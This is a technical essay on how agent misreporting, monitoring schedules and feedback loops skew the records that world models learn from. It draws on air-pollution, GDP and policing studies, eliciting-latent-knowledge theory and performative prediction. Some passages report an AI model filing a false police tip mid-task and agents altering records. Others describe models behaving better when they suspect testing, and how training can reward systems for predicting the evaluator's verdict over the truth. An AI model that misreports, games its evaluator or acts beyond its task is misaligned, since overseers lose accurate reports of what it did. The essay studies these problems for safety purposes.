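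## Agents that change what is recorded

An agent that records a failure as a success distorts the recording process, M. Every attempt still has a record, so this can't be detected by comparing the number of records with the known number of attempts, unlike when developers delete failed runs.

Suppose workers can do a job by action A, which fails 10% of the time, or by action B, which fails 6% of the time. They record 60% of A's failures as successes but record all of B's correctly, perhaps because B's failures set off an alarm. In 1,000 attempts each, A fails 100 times and B 60, but the records contain 40 failures for A and 60 for B. A model fitted to these records predicts failure rates of 4% and 6%, so it ranks A as safer. If a planner uses this model and switches every job to A, 100 of every 1,000 jobs will fail instead of the predicted 40.

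If an action fails with probability p and agents conceal a share h of its failures, then

recorded failure rate = p(1 − h).

A looks safer than B once h exceeds 40%. If the workers concealed 60% of the failures of both actions, the recorded rates would be 4% and 2.4%, which are too low but in the right order. The ranking can be wrong when some failures are easier to hide than others. A planner that minimises recorded failures will then favour the actions whose failures are easy to hide, and so will workers whose manager judges them by the records.

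It is usually hard to know how much agents have concealed. The best evidence comes from cases where someone later obtained a measurement the agents could not influence.

### Air pollution readings in Chinese cities

In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported their own daily air pollution to the central government, which counted their "blue-sky days", when a pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2006 to 2010, a city earned 20 points towards its environmental grade if more than 85% of days were blue-sky days, none if fewer than 30% were, and a proportionate number in between. In that middle range, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point, but reducing a day's index from 300 to 200 added nothing.

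In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) looked for signs of manipulation in air-quality data from 113 cities. No city can control its air precisely, so honest readings just below the limit should be about as common as readings just above it. Their main analysis flagged 61 cities where readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) were suspiciously common just below the limit. Chance alone would flag about six. They found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue-sky.

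They call this evidence suggestive because they had no independent measurements of the air. Temporary factory closures could also bring more days under the limit, although closures shouldn't cause a sharp jump exactly at the limit. The method would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, later estimated that officials had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year.

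Stronger evidence comes from the government's automation of the network around 2013, after which stations sent it their readings in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's automation date. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average after automation. The PM10 instruments stayed the same and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, which is good evidence that the increase came from a change in reporting rather than in air quality.

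The size of the jump is less certain. When Greenstone and colleagues estimated it separately for 74 cities, the average was 28.9 micrograms, or 17.1 when more precise estimates were given more weight. The increase was statistically significant in 33 of them. The researchers also trained a neural network to infer PM10 from satellite and weather data. Its average for the period before automation was 29% higher than the reported one.

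Under-reporting was greater in cities with dirtier air, so the reports understated the difference between clean and dirty cities. A simulator fitted to these reports would probably underestimate how much pollution another power station causes. If a simulator were fitted to reports from both periods without information about the automation, any policy that cities adopted at about the same time would appear to have made the air much dirtier.

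The old reports are hard to correct because the two studies differ on which cities to distrust. Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer ones. The studies cover different years and measure different things. Ghanem and Zhang's statistic reflects how confident an analyst can be that there is a jump at the limit, and a city could heavily understate its pollution without producing such a jump.

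### Growth figures and night lights

Even a rough independent measurement can expose misreporting. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official economic growth with the light that satellites recorded at night. It covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so one growing at 2% a year would report 2.7%. Over 20 years, it would report total growth of 70% when the true figure was 49%.

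Magee and Doces had earlier compared reported growth with night lights in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, and estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Martinez's figure is within this range for an economy that grows by 2% a year.

Another possible explanation is that autocracies have different kinds of economy, which produce less light for the same growth. Martinez found that the gap remained after accounting for many differences between countries. It was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, which the mix of industries doesn't easily explain. But the method uses democracies as its baseline, so it can't detect exaggeration that democracies and autocracies share.

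A simulator of economic policy trained on official figures would overestimate the growth caused by policies that are common in autocracies, because autocracies report some growth that never happened.

### Better behaviour on monitored days

Accurate readings can also mislead if agents behave differently when somebody is measuring. Many air quality stations in the United States measured particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study pollution on the other five days.

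Near 1,193 of these stations, pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution had been above the annual standard the previous month, and close to zero when it had been far below. There was no gap near stations that took readings every day. After 490 stations closed, the gap near them disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days when they would have taken readings.

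Zou found signs that local governments contributed to this. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. But the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, which seems too few to explain the whole gap.

None of this requires a false reading. The pollution really was lower on monitored days, but only those days left a record. If the average on monitored days is R and pollution on the other days is higher by a share g, then

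true average = R(1/6 + 5(1 + g)/6) = R(1 + 5g/6).

With g = 1.6%, the records understate pollution by only about 1.3%. With g = 7%, a county that averages 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre on monitored days has a true average of about 15.3, which is above the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. (This assumes that pollution at ground level rises in proportion to the satellite measure.)

A local government could also skip a scheduled reading when it expects bad air, leaving no record for that day. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou look for this by checking whether stations shut down on days with air quality alerts.

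AI models that suspect they are being tested may likewise behave better than usual. A simulator fitted to their test runs would then predict their behaviour in tests rather than in ordinary use.

### Records with no event behind them

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody.

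Unlike a concealed failure, which misdescribes something that happened, this tip described an event that never happened. These reports contain no evidence that the model was trying to mislead the police. It produced the false record as a by-product of completing a task that involved a form.

False tips from AI agents matter more if they become common and nobody filters them out. Suppose that 5% of genuine tips lead to an arrest, and that a fifth of the tips in a database come from AI agents with nothing to report. The arrest rate in the database is then 4%, and a simulator fitted to it undervalues genuine tips. Anthropic has also published case studies in which AI agents altered records or mislabelled a transcript.

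### Predicting the sensor instead of the world

A world model that learns from records can learn only how likely each record is:

P(o | s, a) = Σ M(o|s',a) T(s'|s,a),

where the sum runs over all possible results s'. Different combinations of M and T can give the same answer. If action A fails 10% of the time and workers conceal 60% of the failures, the recorded failure rate is 4%. It is also 4% if A fails 4% of the time and everyone is honest. As with the icy roads, neither more records of the same type nor a test on held-out records can show which is true.

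The problem gets worse if a planner can choose actions that affect the sensor. For example, a machine may have a fault that has set off an alarm. One action repairs the fault and stops the alarm 90% of the time. Another leaves the fault in place but stops the alarm 99% of the time. Even if a model trained on the alarm perfectly predicts how each action affects it, a planner built to silence the alarm will choose to leave the fault in place.

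However, the model may still contain information about the fault, because hidden events often have visible consequences later. In the example of actions A and B, suppose that 1% of real successes and 20% of concealed failures break down the next month. Of A's 960 recorded successes, 900 are real and 60 are concealed failures, so about 21 (2.2%) break down, compared with 1% of B's. If the model also receives detailed data about each job, it can predict breakdowns better by working out which recorded successes were really failures.

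The model would still output a predicted record, so a developer who wants to know whether a job really failed needs some way to get that information out of the model.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people use camera images to judge how well it is doing. A model trained to predict the images may learn to track the diamond itself, even when the images are misleading. The developers therefore use cases where they know the answer to train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

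The reporter could learn to report what the model has inferred about the diamond, or to predict what a person would conclude from the image. Both give the correct answer whenever the person is right, so the training scores don't distinguish them.

This can happen with the workers' records. Suppose an AI system can tell whether a job failed, and an evaluator uses the records to mark its answers. If the developers train the system only on jobs done by action B, where nobody conceals anything, the evaluator is always right. A system that answers honestly and a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict then give identical answers about those jobs, but different answers when somebody asks about jobs done by action A.

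Training on A can be worse because it may reward dishonesty. Suppose the system can determine that a job failed but not whether the workers concealed the failure. The table shows how many answers per 100 jobs the evaluator would mark correct.

| Share of A's failures concealed | Honest answers | Always answering "success" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 |
| 40% | 96 | 94 |
| 60% | 94 | 96 |
| 100% | 90 | 100 |

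A system scores highest by reporting outcomes honestly until the workers conceal half of the failures. Beyond that point, it scores highest by calling every job a success.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both results. It represents the training environment as a diagram of which variables affect which, including the AI system's answers and its reward. The reward can depend only on what the developers observe. An answer counts as honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's beliefs, even if it is false. A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every set of conditions under consideration.

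According to one theorem, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because it predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting what it believes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. In the table, this happens when workers conceal more than half of the failures.

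The impossibility theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It has two main conditions:

- The evaluator would make mistakes in some conditions that the training does not include.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable during training, so for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, the method may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict. The proof compares two rewards, one for giving the most probable true answer and one for matching the evaluator. The same behaviour maximises both throughout training, so a system that pursues either one is equally acceptable. Outside training, the evaluator makes mistakes, and different answers maximise the two rewards. Yu's proof about hidden confounders works similarly.

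The theorem shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't give the probability that the method will fail. The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others, and the theorem doesn't address whether these preferences help honest or dishonest systems.

Other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The developers and the AI system use the same list of variables, each question refers clearly to one of them, and the evaluator has a correct model of the world. If developers can't train an honest system even with these advantages, they will probably struggle to do so in practice.

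The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the system's answer does not affect anything in the environment that its reward depends on, so it covers a system that only answers questions, but not one that interferes with the sensor the evaluator reads. The impossibility theorem does not need this assumption.

### Ways around the impossibility result

Developers could base their feedback on the system's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which try to work out from those workings what a model represents, but they do not offer a solution. These methods would need testing too. A method tested only on cases where developers already knew the truth might detect what an evaluator would conclude rather than what the system believes, and the test would not reveal the difference.

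The theorem would also not apply to a training method that reliably selected honest systems over equally capable dishonest ones. To show that a method does this, developers would need evidence from conditions where the honest and dishonest systems give different answers, but their own evaluator makes mistakes in those conditions.

It may be easier to improve the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846 and they could check their answers directly. Satellites gave researchers a similar check on Chinese air quality reports, and automation made those reports harder for local officials to influence. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about, but each new measurement reduces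 the number of questions an evaluator can get wrong, provided the agents can't influence the measurement too.

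## Predictions that change the next dataset

In a feedback loop, developers deploy a model, people or machines respond to it, and the developers fit the next model to records of those responses.

A feedback loop can correct an error in the data. The icy-road log made fast driving look safer, so a planner that relies on it drives every trip fast. Of the next 10,000 trips, about 2,100 end in a crash. Once the developers add these trips to the log, the recorded crash rate for fast driving rises from 5.8% to 15.9%, well above the 9.1% for slow driving. The next model therefore recommends driving slowly.

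A loop doesn't correct the opposite error, in which the model underrates an action. The planner avoids that action, so no new records show the mistake, as in Zhu and colleagues' example.

### When retraining settles down

The roads in that example stay the same whatever the model predicts, but often a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In one of its examples, a bank charges customers more interest if it expects them to default, which makes them more likely to default.

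Suppose the default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. The first model predicts 10%, the bank raises its interest rates, and 15% of customers default. The next model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The predictions approach 20%, where the predicted rate equals the actual rate.

In general, let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ(z;θ) be the model's loss (its error) on a case z. Retraining on the latest data gives

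θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z;θ)] for z drawn from D(θₜ).

A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here the sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its minimum, and the smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, which uses squared error, β equals γ and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round, from 10 percentage points to 5 to 2.5.

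Without this condition, retraining may never settle. If an app predicts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and leave it clear. The next model predicts a clear bridge, so drivers return and jam it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when people act only once a prediction crosses a threshold.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the bridge example, a model that averaged all past days would approach a forecast of 50% instead of swinging between extremes.

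In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers targets that depend partly on something the model can't influence, such as the intrinsic quality of a product. With suitable regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), retraining converges to the direction of this stable signal, even if the model's own influence on the target is far larger. The right direction doesn't guarantee the right scale, so a model could rank products correctly and still exaggerate the differences between them.

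A stable model is not necessarily a good one. At the bank's stable point, the model correctly predicts that 20% of customers will default, so it passes any test on current records, but the bank's interest rates cause half of those defaults. If the bank uses a model that predicts a default rate of θ, the model's expected squared error on the resulting data is 0.10 + 0.3θ, which is 0.16 at the stable point. A model that predicted no defaults would have an error of 0.10, because the bank would keep its rates low and only 10% of customers would default.

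Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest such error performatively optimal. They prove that its distance from any stable point is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the bank, this bound is 50 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. Researchers often aim for stability anyway because, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it is easier to certify and the main methods for reaching it need only retraining.

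### Patrols that follow their own records

Police forces can create a feedback loop by sending patrols where they have recorded crime before. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to model one officer patrolling two districts. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

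Suppose a visit to either district has the same chance of uncovering a crime. The share of red balls then settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black, the final share of patrols in A averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. An old imbalance therefore persists however many years of data the police collect. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

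When the rates differ even slightly, the loop eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. By their standard, a fair allocation would be proportional to crime, which would give B 52%.

With rates this close, the runaway is extremely slow. If the counts start equal and we ignore chance, A's records would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B received 90% of the patrols. The old imbalance is the more realistic danger here. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more and records expire sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, giving each record a 1% chance of expiring every day. Within 1,000 days, nearly all the patrols were going to the district with more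 crime, which should have received 56.7%.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If these reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, the paper's formula gives that district about 60% of patrols.

The proposed correction discards a share of each district's records equal to its share of patrols. Suppose district A receives 900 of 1,000 visits and district B receives 100, and a tenth of visits to either district uncover a crime. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, the patrol shares varied wildly between runs without this correction and fluctuated around the right value with it.

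The urn model treats the number of recorded crimes as the amount of crime. A world model that took the number of patrol visits as an input would avoid this error, since 90 crimes in 900 visits and 10 in 100 both give a rate of 10%. But neither model works for a district that no officer visits, and both assume that officers are equally likely to discover and record a given crime in each district.

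### Learners that gain by changing their data

Unlike the police in the urn model, who don't benefit from the skew, some learners can score better by changing their data than by predicting it well. In a version of another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it matches the chance of heads it produces. A forecast of 83% produces heads only 77% of the time, but its expected error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

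Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when a learner acts on an opportunity to improve its performance by changing its own inputs. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender could become more accurate by learning what users like or by making their tastes more predictable. The incentive to change users is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training.

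One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but a learner that always cooperates earns more in the long run. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is improving its own future conditions, which are not part of its objective.

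Ordinary training almost never revealed the incentive, but population-based training often did, especially with many learners and frequent selection. This method trains a group of learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happen to cooperate face better conditions, so they score well and get copied. The rewards are the same in both methods, so developers could introduce this behaviour just by changing the training method.

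Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed in three of five runs, without any population. The cause is a selection effect. Suppose a learner has spent half its time mostly cooperating and half mostly defecting, departing from its current habit in 5% of rounds. About 90% of its cooperative moves followed a cooperative move, as did about 10% of its defections. Its average reward was about −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting, although defecting would have earned more in every round. The previous move, which the learner does not observe, is a hidden confounder, like the ice.

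Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for the next learner, so it gains no advantage in selection. In most of their tests, this brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, but with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20%.

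Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service where users were designed to become more interested in whatever topic the recommender showed them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, even with context swapping. Swapping also requires copies of the environment that don't influence one another, and a developer whose model affects a whole city or market has only one environment.

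### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model can also make errors within a single run by treating an action it has just chosen as if an expert had chosen it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

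The model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize, so P(prize | A=a) = 1. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one half the time. It then predicts the prize with certainty, as if its own guess showed where the prize was, but the correct probability is P(prize | do(a)) = ½.

Over several rounds, the mistake affects the model's later choices too. If u is the hidden information, a the action and o the result, the two ways of updating are

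- treating the action as evidence: P(u | a, o) ∝ p(u) π(a|u) P(o|u,a)
- treating it as an intervention: P(u | do(a), o) ∝ p(u) P(o|u,a).

The second formula omits the expert's policy π, because the expert did not choose the action.

Ortega and colleagues tried both on five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model treats its own choice as evidence, picking a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best by six. A loss then divides those odds by three. So after one pick and one loss, the model's confidence that the machine is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

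In one of the three runs with the faulty update, the model played a bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It also settled on a bad machine in another of those runs. In all three runs with the correct update, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

The correct update requires either knowing what the expert knew or using a training method that doesn't need that information. Ortega and colleagues suggest letting the model act, then asking an expert who can see the hidden information what they would have done. They say that learning the same behaviour from recordings alone is an open problem. The delusion is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

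### Retraining on what really happened

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a feedback loop can correct self-delusion. Suppose developers record the box-opening model's choices and their real results. Half of those records show a frog and half show the prize. A model retrained on them learns the correct 50% chance of finding the prize, because the choices no longer depend on where the prize is. If developers mix in an equal number of the expert's records and don't label who acted, the model learns 75% instead.

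To test this, the researchers trained a small model on games in which experts set 15 switches to match a secret code. The code's last five digits changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished, and expected the same after its own guesses. Retraining on its own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so most of the improvement was in its expectations rather than its play.

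Douglas and colleagues also identify predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses an action as though a less competent player would make the later moves. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners began with a heart. A model asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would pick two more and be certain to win.

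Here too, the remedy is to retrain the model on its own winning games. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in games with a simple win or loss, if the initial model has some chance of making every move. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

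Robotics developers now run similar loops on world models. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes a procedure that trains a policy inside a world model, runs the policy on real tasks, and fits the world model to the new recordings before training the policy again. *Rollback* (2026) explains why this refitting is necessary. A world model first learns from human operators, who produce few of the contacts that a failing policy does. The model may therefore show a block staying upright when it should topple, and the search for better actions can exploit this error and count the result as a success. As the policy improves, it also moves towards states that the model's data cover least.

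The new recordings alone don't show whether the retrained world model is better overall. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests keeping a retrained model only if the policy trained in it does better on later real tasks, a check that current loops leave out.

### Training on generated data

These loops bring in real results. If a model learns only from its predecessor's output, errors can accumulate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to this problem, known as model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and the output of later models may barely resemble the original data.

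Suppose a hazard occurs in one of every 1,000 runs, and each generation of a simulator learns only from 1,000 runs generated by the last one. There is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no example of the hazard. If it contains none and the next model copies the frequencies in its data, neither that model nor any later one will generate the hazard. Shumailov and colleagues found milder damage when they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on generated text. Performance got worse, but only slightly if they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

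Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming results depend on deleting all earlier data after each generation, which developers don't do. A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose each model estimates an average from n cases with standard deviation σ, then generates n more. If each generation replaces the last, the variance of the error after T generations is Tσ²/n. If the data accumulate, it is

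(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. After 100 generations, the typical error is ten times its original size with replacement, but only 1.28 times with accumulation.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a similar result for a broad family of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under standard smoothness conditions, the error stays small even as the share of real data approaches zero, if each generation adds enough cases. They also construct models that violate these conditions and collapse quickly, even though the original data remain in the training set. In one construction, the second model has a substantial chance of being badly wrong although the first is excellent.

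*Context Collapse* (2026) looks more pessimistic. It reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Barzilai and Shamir point out that this proof concerns a different situation, a single round of training in which some labels come from a fixed, faulty source. Such a source causes a permanent error, but the error need not grow. If one record in 1,000 comes from a source that reads 10 degrees too high, the average will be 0.01 degrees too high however many records there are.

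The 2026 review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. But Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases even when data accumulate, and say it is unclear how many or how quickly. For a simulator used in safety tests, these cases may matter most.

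This research treats the original data as the truth, but a world model's original data may already be skewed. If the developers of the icy-road model kept every real trip and added millions of simulated ones, the model would avoid collapse but still predict that fast driving is safer.

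## Bounds on what skewed data can show

The icy-road log puts bounds on how often drivers would crash if somebody imposed a speed on them, though adding simulated trips to it won't reveal the exact rate. It contains 5,000 fast trips with 290 crashes and 5,000 slow trips with 455. If all 10,000 drivers had gone fast, those 290 would still have crashed, so the crash rate would have been at least 2.9%.

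Statisticians call this partial identification. It means deriving the range of answers consistent with the data and stated assumptions, where these do not settle on a single answer. The economist Charles Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, derived bounds that need very few assumptions. For the icy roads, the first step is to separate the drivers who went fast from those who went slowly:

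P(crash | do(fast)) = P(fast) × P(crash | fast) + P(slow) × c.

Here c is the share of the slow drivers who would have crashed if they had gone fast. The first term is 0.5 × 5.8%, or 2.9%. The log contains no information about c, but c must be between 0 and 1, so the second term is between 0 and 50%. The crash rate under imposed fast driving is then between 2.9% and 52.9%. In the example, 90% of the slow drivers are on ice, so c is 36.2%, which gives the correct rate of 21%. The same steps give a range of 4.6% to 54.6% for slow driving.

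Each interval is 50 points wide because half the drivers chose the other speed, and a million more trips would not narrow it. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the log cannot show which speed is safer. The same is true of any log with two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, because the possible difference in outcome rates between the actions always spans 100 percentage points and includes zero. On the icy roads, the difference could be anywhere from −51.7 to +48.4 points.

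Computing such bounds doesn't require a specialised model. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating them, and a general-purpose predictor for tables, combined with explicit formulas, had the smallest errors at the ends of the intervals.

### Limiting what the drivers knew

The upper limit of 52.9% is reached only if every slow driver would have crashed at high speed, which would require remarkable foresight from the drivers. An analyst who thinks the drivers' hidden information was weaker than that can state a limit on its influence and get a narrower range.

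The usual way to state it is the marginal sensitivity model, which comes from Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*. It compares the odds that an agent takes action a given the recorded situation s with the odds given the hidden information u as well:

1/Γ ≤ [π(a|s,u) / (1 − π(a|s,u))] ÷ [π(a|s) / (1 − π(a|s))] ≤ Γ.

The sensitivity parameter Γ is the largest factor by which hidden information may raise or lower the odds of an action. If Γ is 1, the hidden information has no influence. The drivers in the example go fast on half of all trips, so their overall odds of going fast are 1. The odds are 9 on dry roads, where they go fast 90% of the time, and 1/9 on ice. The true Γ is therefore 9.

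To see how Γ limits the crash rate, suppose first that an analyst knew how each driver chose. The fast trips are an unfair sample of roads, and the analyst could correct for this by giving each one the weight

w = π(fast) / π(fast|u).

An icy fast trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a dry one gets 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. The 200 icy crashes and 90 dry ones then count as 1,050 crashes in 5,000 trips, which gives the correct crash rate of 21%.

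The log doesn't show which trips were icy, but the limit on the odds is also a limit on the weights:

π(a) + (1 − π(a))/Γ ≤ w ≤ π(a) + Γ(1 − π(a)).

With Γ = 9, every weight lies between 0.556 and 5. The weights on the fast trips must also average 1, because the correction changes only the mix of roads. The crash rate for fast driving is highest if every crash has the largest weight, which gives 5.8% × 5 = 29%. It is lowest if every crash has the smallest weight, which gives 3.2%. In both cases, permitted weights on the safe trips can bring the average to 1. The same calculation for slow driving gives an interval of 5.1% to 45.5%.

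The intervals contain the true rates, 21% and 5.5% respectively. The upper limit for fast driving is above 21% because it is calculated as if all 290 crashes happened on ice, when 90 happened on dry roads.

An analyst who assumed Γ = 3 would use weights between 0.667 and 2, which would give intervals of 3.9% to 11.6% for fast driving and 6.1% to 18.2% for slow driving. These intervals look more useful, but neither contains the true value.

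The better the drivers are at avoiding danger, the larger Γ has to be. As before, let q be the share of icy trips that they drive fast, and suppose they drive fast on a share 1 − q of dry trips. Then Γ = (1 − q)/q:

| q | True Γ | Imposed fast driving | Imposed slow driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 21% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 3 | 7.7% to 23% | 5.2% to 15.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.2% to 29% | 5.1% to 45.5% |
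| 0% | no limit | 1% to 51% | 5% to 55% |

If drivers never go fast on ice, only Manski's bounds are safe to use on their log. These figures also leave out sampling error, which the weights magnify. With 5,000 fast trips, the recorded rate of 5.8% has a margin of about ±0.65 percentage points, so the upper limit of 29% has a margin of about ±3 percentage points.

### Where a value of Γ could come from

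No analysis of the log can estimate Γ, because the icy world produces the same records as one in which drivers pick their speed at random and Γ is 1.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) recommends asking experts, such as the doctors who made the recorded decisions. An investigator could also watch some of the decisions. A few hundred trips with an observer on board would show how often drivers go fast on ice, even if too few ended in a crash to estimate the crash rates. But the observer would measure only the influence of ice, so the true Γ may be higher if drivers also react to something the observer doesn't notice.

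Another approach uses a recorded variable as a benchmark. Suppose the log includes rain, and drivers go fast on 30% of rainy trips. Since they go fast on 50% of all trips, rain changes their odds by a factor of 2.3. An analyst might argue that no hidden variable is likely to matter more than rain. Under that assumption, the highest possible crash rate for fast driving on the icy roads would be 9.7%, less than half the true figure. The benchmark is least reliable when the record omits what agents care about most.

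An analyst can also report how large Γ must be before the conclusion fails, instead of choosing a value for it. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, describe this as a common strategy. In the icy-road log, fast driving looks safer until the intervals for the two speeds start to overlap, at Γ = 9.1/5.8, or about 1.57. Hidden information that raised a driver's chance of going fast from 50% to 61% would be enough to make them overlap. Most people who have driven in winter would say ice affects a driver's choice of speed more than that, so they should not trust the log's ranking.

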